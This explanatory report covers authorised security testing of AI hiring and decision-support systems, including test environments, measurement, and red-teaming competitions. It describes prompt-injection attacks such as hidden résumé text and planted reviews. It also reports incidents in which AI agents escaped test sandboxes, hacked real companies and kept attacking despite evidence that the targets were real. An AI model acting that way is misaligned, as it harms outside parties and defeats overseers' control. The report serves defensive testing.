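*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an analysis by the research-advocacy project Disclose.io, examined ten AI measures in seven US states. Four of the measures are now law. None of the ten makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. However, Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes an authorised test.

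Disclose.io expects the measures to make authorised testing harder indirectly. They require large AI developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives the developers another reason to block requests that look like hacking. A tester with a signed agreement might then find that a model refuses to help write test cases. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and notes that AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted.

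### What European law requires of the system

While computer-misuse law restricts the tester, Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts duties on suppliers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include most software for screening job applicants. These systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

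The article requires suppliers, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction in a résumé fits the second description well, but a plausible lie about experience fits it less well, because a model that accepts the lie may still be working as intended.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, so a test result can't by itself establish that a system complies. It also doesn't give outsiders permission to test. A vendor that wants evidence that its system resists manipulation still has to authorise someone to look for weaknesses.

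The EU has postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

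## Building an isolated test environment

A vendor that authorises a test needs somewhere to run it without displacing real applicants, so testers work in an isolated environment, a copy of the system with no route to live systems, real records or uninvolved people. They copy the decision-making parts as exactly as they can and replace anything that could affect someone outside the test.

### Why the copy needs more than the model

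The quickest test is to paste a résumé's text into the model and look at the score, but this leaves out the document parser and the decision rule.

If an applicant hides a list of skills in white text, a tester who pastes in only the visible words will miss any effect of the hidden skills on the score, even if the employer's parser would have extracted them. A tester who pastes in a hidden command can overestimate its effect, because the parser might have discarded it. Testing with a different parser can also mislead, because tools differ in whether they extract hidden text, as Keuper found.

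The decision rule can contain a fault that testing the model alone would not reveal. Suppose applicants need a score of 0.70, but the employer's software rounds scores to one decimal place before comparing them with that threshold. A manipulation that raises an applicant's score from 0.62 to 0.66 would then succeed, because 0.66 rounds to 0.7, whereas the honest score rounds to 0.6. In a test of the model alone, the attack would appear to fail because 0.66 is below 0.70.

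The model version and the prompts also have to match, since a different reviewing prompt can change how far a hidden instruction moves the score. The provider may update the model halfway through a test, so testers should fix and record the version. The copy then goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the live system. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about simulated networks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that faithful staging copies are rare. Keeping one up to date takes time that engineers would rather spend on securing the real system.

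### What each part prevents and costs

| Part | Harm it prevents | Realism it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model, prompts, parser and decision rule | Test attacks changing live decisions | Falls behind when the live system changes |
| Synthetic or consented records | Exposure of private data | Invented files are tidier and more alike than real ones |
| Simulated email, payment and database tools | Messages, refunds and edits that affect real people | A stand-in may accept actions the real service would refuse |
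| No route to live networks | Contact with outside organisations | The system can't search the current web |
| Separate credentials | A mistake in the copy opening live accounts | Test accounts may have different permissions |
| Full logs | Harm that goes unnoticed or that nobody can trace | Very little |
| Reset after each run | One test influencing the next | Attacks that build up over several visits can't work |

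Unrealistically clean test records can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Résumés generated from one template would lack the stray watermarks and odd formatting that set off the hireEZ detector's false alarms. Old résumés from consenting volunteers would include some of these irregularities. The testers also need a full pool of applicants to reproduce the cut to the top ten.

A simulated email tool stores messages without delivering them, and a simulated payment tool returns a confirmation without moving money. If the real payment service rejects refunds above the original price, the simulated tool should too. Otherwise, the testers may count a $1,074.99 refund as a successful attack when the real service would have rejected it.

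AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation in its guidance: limiting which tools a model can use, preventing it from compromising the computer it runs on, and controlling its access to other systems over the network. A purchasing assistant that sends emails needs all three, while a résumé scorer that only returns a number needs few limits on tools. If the model belongs to another company, the test copy must connect to that company's service but needs no other outside connection. A purchasing assistant that normally searches the web can search a saved set of pages instead.

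A reset restores the files, database and memory to their starting state. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its testing software, describes isolated environments that can be given separate files for each test case. To study an attack that plants something in an assistant's memory and exploits it a week later, testers should treat both stages as one run and reset only after the second.

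### Realism against isolation

AISI has faced this trade-off when testing whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. It began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable computer. These are easy to score but unlike a real company's network. Ghanem says they typically consist of a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with no convincing false leads and nobody watching for intruders.

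AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are larger simulated networks with several operating systems, firewalls between machines and the monitoring tools that defenders use. A document on one machine may hold a clue about another part of the network. AISI runs the ranges as virtual machines on its own servers, which gives it control over every connection and, in Ghanem's view, a fairly safe way to run software with known flaws. Up to this point, realism and isolation don't conflict, because even an elaborate simulated network can have no outside connection.

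A test environment can't fully reproduce real conditions. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms, so they are easier targets than many real networks. Similarly, tests on a copy of a hiring system that leaves out the recruiter would overstate how many manipulated applications lead to interviews.

Isolation conflicts sharply with realism when testers want agents to use the live internet. In July 2026 AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the actions, reports that the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

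AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. Testing decision support seldom requires this risk. Testers can use a saved set of web pages to check whether a planted review changes a recommendation, though not whether the review would rank highly in a live search.

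A copy can also work like the live system and still look like a test to the model. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had yet observed. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in use, so the results could be too favourable. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how distinguishable simulated audits are from real use. An employer could do something similar by showing a model pairs of logs, one from the live system and one from the copy, and asking it to pick out the copy. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the invented records probably need work.

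### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

| Developer | Disclosed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a further incident later | Three organisations, then others in the further incident |
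| OpenAI | 4 August | The owner of a real website |
| Meta | 5 August | One unnamed company |
| Google | 18 September | Three unnamed companies |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found six runs in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

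The most serious case affected a company that had the same name as a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public index. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's credentials. An internal research model entered a third organisation's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed anything.

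Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that its first search had missed. A broader search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure because, it said, the models had believed the real systems were simulated. It has since withdrawn part of that explanation, saying it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

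When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own once it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. A tester therefore can't rely on a model to detect that it has left the test.

The other developers have published less. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that Irregular's error gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's system. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three incidents from May. Google's model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. Google told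 the companies and said they were not harmed, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario whose fictional company name turned out to match a real web domain. Anthropic instead describes a separate scenario for each of its first three incidents. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular says it has fixed the problem, but a critic quoted by The Record objected that Irregular's post gives no dates or criteria that would let outsiders check this.

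### What changed afterwards

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also concluded that it needs to recheck invented names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the scenario is written. Google says Irregular has changed its testing processes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and has resumed them under new rules for its partners:

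- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Credentials for the model's own service stay outside the environment.
- The model first tries to find weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved.
- The prompt states what is in scope, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
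- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic also built software that blocks suspected escapes in real time. In the company's later assessment, the software reliably caught the known incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they also treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

### Which lessons carry over

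These were all cyber tests in which the developers had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. A résumé scorer that can only return a number could not have done any of this, but an agent that settles refunds, sends emails or searches the web could affect outsiders if its test copy has an open connection, even though nobody has asked it to attack.

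For example, a tester who makes up a supplier and gives it a plausible email address may be writing to a real company. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for testing, so nobody can own one, but the model can infer from such an address that it is in a test. Blocking all outgoing email lets the tester use a realistic address safely.

A few trial runs can't establish that the environment is sealed. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing an incident in 100 trial runs would be

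$$1-0.9999^{100}\approx1\%$$

Testing the connection directly takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on a model happening to use it.

Logs prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. According to a letter published by Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest incident in Anthropic's first disclosure went undetected for about three months, and the fourth for about seven months. In a manipulation test, every submission may look suspicious, so an alarm for suspicious text would be useless. An alarm for any attempt to contact an outside address would be much easier to act on.

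The rule about solvable tasks also applies here, because agents look for another way to complete a task when the intended one is missing. If the testers forget to load the order record into the copy, a refund agent may rely on the buyer's figure instead. The testers would then record a successful manipulation that the live system might have resisted.

Anthropic's advice to put the scope in the prompt is harder to follow when testing decision support, because the prompt is part of the system under test. An added warning about forbidden actions could make the agent more resistant to manipulation than the live version. Testers should therefore enforce the limits mainly through the network and the simulated tools, and leave the prompt unchanged.

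### Keeping planted material out of live systems

The package that Mythos 5 published shows how test material can harm people unconnected with the test. A false review planted to test a shopping assistant could do the same if the test copy shared its document index with the live product. Real customers would receive the false review as evidence until someone removed it. If the two shared a memory store, an instruction to trust an invented supplier could affect real purchases weeks after the test.

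Training data is the hardest place to clean, because deleting a document doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. If a vendor trains on its logs, its next model might learn a false refund policy from the test. Leaked material also makes later tests less reliable. Ghanem notes that solutions to public hacking challenges are effectively available online, because players publish them. A model that has learned a set of attack texts may resist those texts but still accept the same claims when they are reworded.

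Resetting the copy doesn't remove anything that has leaked from it. In the AISI incident, OpenAI's model reused a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Testers can make leaks easier to find by putting a different random phrase in each planted document and later searching the live index, memory and training files for those phrases. They should also exclude the test logs from training, since the logs contain every planted text.

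### An acceptance check

Before testing begins, someone who didn't build the environment should run this check:

1. Put some consented past cases through the copy. The extracted text and the decisions should match the live system's records, allowing for ordinary variation in the model's answers.
2. Try to reach an outside address from every machine in the copy. Only the connection to the model should work.
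3. Search for the owner of every invented name, domain and email address.
4. Confirm that the test credentials fail on the live system and that the copy contains no live ones.
5. Send an email, issue a refund and edit a record. Each should appear in the logs and nowhere outside the copy.
6. Complete each task by hand using only what the copy contains.
7. Plant a document with a random phrase, reset the copy and search for the phrase in its files, index and memory, and in the live ones.
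8. Attempt a forbidden action. The run should stop and the stop contact should receive an alert.

If any step fails, the testers should fix the fault and repeat the whole check, because a repair to one part can open a connection in another.

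## Running the tests and measuring the results

Once the copy passes its acceptance check, the testers can attack it. In the earlier example, an employer's software ranks 400 applicants and shows a recruiter the top ten. The employer and the vendor have agreed to let testers submit invented résumés with hidden text and false claims. The figures are made up, but the steps address problems that have come up in real tests.

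### One exercise from start to finish

The testers first name the decision an attacker would want, which here is an interview for someone with two years' experience when the job requires five. The applicant has to reach the top ten before that can happen, so the testers count an attack on the software as successful if it gets the applicant there. They then record whether the recruiter offers an interview. Getting the model to follow a hidden command would be a poor goal, because the model could follow it and still rank the applicant 200th. The testers write the goal down before they see any results so they can't redefine success afterwards.

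The testers also specify what the attacker knows. An ordinary applicant has read the job advertisement and can send one file, while a better-placed attacker has a trial account for the same product and can try 50 drafts on it. The testers report results for the two attackers separately, because an average wouldn't accurately describe either.

Before any attack, the testers record clean runs. They create 100 applicants with two years' experience, put each in turn into the pool of 400 and run the ranking five times. If two of the 100 reach the top ten in some runs but not in others, those changes are due to chance, and without the clean runs the testers might attribute similar changes to an attack. They also put 1,000 honest résumés through the detector to count false alarms.

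Testers start with attacks that any applicant could copy, such as a hidden list of skills or a sentence of praise. If an attack fails, they check the logs to find out why. If the parser discarded a hidden command, the testers still don't know whether the model would resist it, and the same command might work after the vendor changes the parser.

If the detector flags every résumé that contains hidden text, the testers adapt by putting the invented skills in ordinary visible sentences. Adapting the attack can change the result completely, as it did for the published detectors described earlier. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave an early example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested AI agents running on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded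 in 11% of cases, while the strongest new one, written for this model with testers from the UK's AISI, succeeded in 81%.

The testers had written the new attacks using a random selection of tasks and measured them on other tasks, so the 81% didn't come from tailoring the text to the test cases. The employer's testers can do the same by developing an attack using three job descriptions and measuring it on ten others.

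Recruiters then review top-ten lists that contain both manipulated and honest résumés, with the usual summaries and time per file. They know the applicants are invented, but the employer tells them only afterwards that some files contained manipulation. They may still check more carefully than on a normal day, so the result will probably overstate how much manipulation they normally catch. The testers also record what recruiters do with the honest files, because a recruiter who rejects every applicant would stop every attack.

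The vendor then repairs the system so that it compares each claimed skill with the jobs listed on the résumé. The testers rerun the attack that worked before, and someone who knows about the repair uses the trial account to design a new one.

### What to report

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair, old attack | After the repair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate: manipulated applicants who reached the top ten | 24 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
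| Decision flip rate: interview decisions that changed | 14 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Honest applicants whom the software shortlisted or rejected correctly | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Honest résumés wrongly flagged | 4 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Drafts tried while developing the attack | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The repair looks almost perfect when tested against the old attack. The new attack still succeeds more than half as often as the old one did before the repair, but it took 40 drafts to develop. The repair is therefore a real improvement against ordinary applicants, who can't test drafts, but only a small one against anyone with a trial account.

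The repair also makes the system wrongly flag more honest people. If the employer receives 200,000 résumés, that number rises from about 800 to 6,000. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on what happens to those people, so the testers should report false alarms and accuracy on honest cases next to the attack figures. They should also measure attacker effort by working hours, expertise and access as well as the number of drafts.

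An average change in score can't replace these measures. If the threshold for an interview is 0.70, an attack that raises a score from 0.25 to 0.65 doesn't change the decision, but one that raises it from 0.69 to 0.71 does.

For the same reason, the flip rate depends on which applicants the testers choose. An attack that adds 0.02 to each score would flip every decision if all the test applicants scored 0.69, and none if they all scored 0.25. The test applicants should therefore have a realistic spread of scores, or the testers should report flip rates separately for people near the threshold and people far from it.

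### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts with one attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1.0\%$$

If an attack's true success rate is above about 1%, more than 95% of 300-attempt tests will produce at least one success. When a test of another size produces no successes, the equivalent 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

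This bound applies only to the attack that the testers tried, on the version of the system and the kind of applicant they tested. The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers ran 30 résumés ten times each, and the model gave the same result every time for a given résumé, they made only 30 independent attempts. The upper bound would then be about 10%.

Even a rate below the bound can matter when people try often. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

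$$1-0.995^{200}\approx63\%$$

The 200 attempts could come from one persistent seller on a marketplace or from 200 applicants who copied the same trick. An attack with this success rate would also fail all 300 attempts in the test about 22% of the time.

In 2025, CAISI tested the effect of repetition by trying to induce each of five unwanted actions 25 times. The actions ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every action had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The average was lower because success rates varied widely between actions, and some remained hard to induce. Testers should therefore report results for each action separately, especially as sending a harmless email matters much less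 than running a malicious program.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, worked with AI developers and government institutes to run a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

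In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. This is close to manipulating decision support, because the user relies on the summary to decide what to do next. Other scenarios involve coding, shopping, healthcare and approving requests.

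In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. Software checked whether the tested model had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the tested model's final answer concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check. Its overall attack success rate was therefore 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. No people acted as users, so the figures don't measure how many of these answers would have deceived someone.

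The success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a text, read the model's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts. Across all models, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

A model can also be vulnerable in many scenarios even if few attempts succeed. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. At its 0.5% success rate per attempt, the calculation above gives an attacker with 200 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but that rate is an average across scenarios. An attacker would probably do better than 63% in some of the 13 and might never succeed in the other 24.

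The competition gave attackers several advantages that they would seldom have in practice:

- They saw the whole conversation into which the model would read their text.
- They knew the exact action they had to cause.
- They could see which tools the agent had used, though not the full description of every tool.
- The organisers asked model providers to switch off any filters that normally screen for attacks.

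Most of the models also ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering, and Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with it. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. That is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but the rates include experiments by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same access could do better than the average. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

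### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises that attacks transferred well from robust models to weaker ones, but not the other way round.

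An employer with a small testing budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on robust models, if it can get them. The organisers share the full data only with the British and American government institutes, and give each developer the attacks on its own models. They also published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any closed model. Passing a test that uses these would therefore be weak evidence that a system running on a leading commercial model is robust.

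The reruns also showed that a single success can be luck. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, although repeats against the Claude and GPT models still succeeded at least half the time. The competition scored each attack only once. Testers who want to know how dangerous a particular attack is should repeat it and include the failed attempts when calculating its success rate.

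### Running the same attacks on every model

In a competition, people choose what to attack, so some models and scenarios get more skilled attention than others. A benchmark avoids this by using a fixed set of attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents one for agents that work through a computer's command line. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing software and organising files, and 56 attacks, such as stealing passwords or altering data. The attacks appear in places an agent would look while working, including file names, settings and the output of other programs.

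The researchers ran the tasks with and without attacks on 19 models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model that read the logs, and 15.4% as measured by software that checked for traces such as a stolen file. The attacks also interfered with the models' assigned tasks. For example, they lowered GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 77.5% to 62.6%.

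The results of the two scoring methods differ much more for individual models than the averages suggest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the log reader found successful attacks in 3.2% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, while the software found them in 11.4%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the 3.2% as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit had cut Sonnet's runs short. People who checked a sample of the verdicts found that the log reader tended to miss successful attacks. Verdicts from a panel of three models matched the human verdicts much more closely.

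A ranking test doesn't need a judge, because software can check whether an applicant is in the top ten. Summaries are harder to score because a misleading one may contain only true sentences, so people should check at least a sample of the judge's verdicts.

INFUSE also shows how much an attack's success can depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test program and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. Only 102 of 456 repetitions (22%) succeeded. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since successful attacks often fail on a second try in the same setting. Still, a success rate from someone else's test program is a poor estimate of the rate in the employer's product.

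Tests of defences give another reason to measure how well a model completes its legitimate tasks. On a subset of especially vulnerable tasks, with five models, warning the model about injected instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, so a vendor could not learn from an average over several models how the same warning would affect its own system.

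These tasks are very different from screening résumés. An attacker can get an agent with command-line access to steal a password, whereas most attackers who manipulate decision support only have to make the system misjudge something. The 19.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many hiring decisions an applicant could change.

### People and software as attackers

Automated red-teaming uses software to write, vary or select attacks, while in human red-teaming people think of them. In the comparison described earlier, human competitors succeeded in all 29 scenarios and an automated search succeeded in 69%. But that comparison involved many people and agents doing simulated office work, so it doesn't show that one tester would beat the software on a résumé screener.

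People seem particularly good at finding new ideas. In the 2026 competition, one participant's template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers found five such families of widely applicable attacks, and a single person had written each of the first four. Hiring a few skilled testers may therefore be more useful than recruiting a crowd, although the organisers could hardly have known in advance who they would be.

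Software is better than people at repeating tests, because it can run the same 300 attempts after every update, spend equal effort on every model and keep an exact count of its failures. People get tired, copy whatever worked last time and switch to easier targets, so their success rates are hard to compare. But the fixed attacks in a benchmark become less useful as developers train models to resist them. CAISI sees this as a reason to hold competitions, because dedicated people keep finding attacks that existing benchmarks don't contain.

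The employer can use both people and software to run the tests. A person who reads the job advertisement might think of a cover letter that falsely says the company waives its degree requirement for referred candidates. Software can then put versions of that claim into 300 applications and measure how often it works. If the rate is unexpectedly low, a person should read some of the failures, because a small change in wording may make the claim work.

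### SABER and military systems

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to build a red team that can test AI outside a laboratory, through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *SABER* page says nobody has demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown.

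The programme covers self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan with repeated exercises. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that after four months of planning, testers would spend nine months on ground vehicles, repeat the process with drones and then write up the methods. He wants them to examine sensors, data links and the surroundings as well as the model, since an enemy could interfere with any of these.

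Like the employer's testers, the red team will work with different amounts of information about its target, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Comparing the results should show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge.

As far as public records show, SABER is still awarding contracts and developing tools. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar, which republishes government contract notices, lists an award of about $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin in the same month. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If that contract runs its full length, the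 work will continue into 2028. No results are public yet, and the military may keep some secret.

Even if SABER's exercises succeed, they would leave most military decision support untested. The programme concentrates on models that classify what sensors detect, and DARPA told bidders that large language models are excluded. SABER might show whether a decoy can fool a vehicle's camera, but not whether false reports can change an AI-written intelligence summary.

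### Why a passed exercise doesn't prove security

If the vendor repairs its screening system again and the next 300 attempts all fail, the employer has an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of the attack it tried. That bound doesn't cover attacks nobody thought of, however many times the employer repeats the same text. If CAISI's testers had stopped after the existing attacks, they would have reported a success rate of 11% and missed the weakness that led to the 81% rate.

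An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security, as when the spending limit cut Claude Sonnet's runs short. In the hiring test, the parser might have crashed on the manipulated files. The testers can check for such problems by switching off the system's defences and running an attack they know works. If that attack also fails, the test itself may be faulty.

The scope of the exercise also limits what it can show. These testers agreed not to attack the applicant database, so their result doesn't cover an intruder who changes a score there. A real attacker may have more time than the testers, and one who can try 5,000 drafts has a good chance of finding something that testers limited to 50 would miss.

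A passing test result also goes out of date. A new model, parser, prompt or detector can reopen an old weakness. So can a decision to shortlist 20 applicants instead of ten, because candidates near the new cutoff need a smaller boost to make the list. The employer should rerun its saved attacks after every change and regularly pay people to look for new ones. Software can do the reruns cheaply. Until the next change, the employer can fairly claim that a particular attack, by someone with a stated amount of access, probably succeeds less than 1% of the time against the version it tested.
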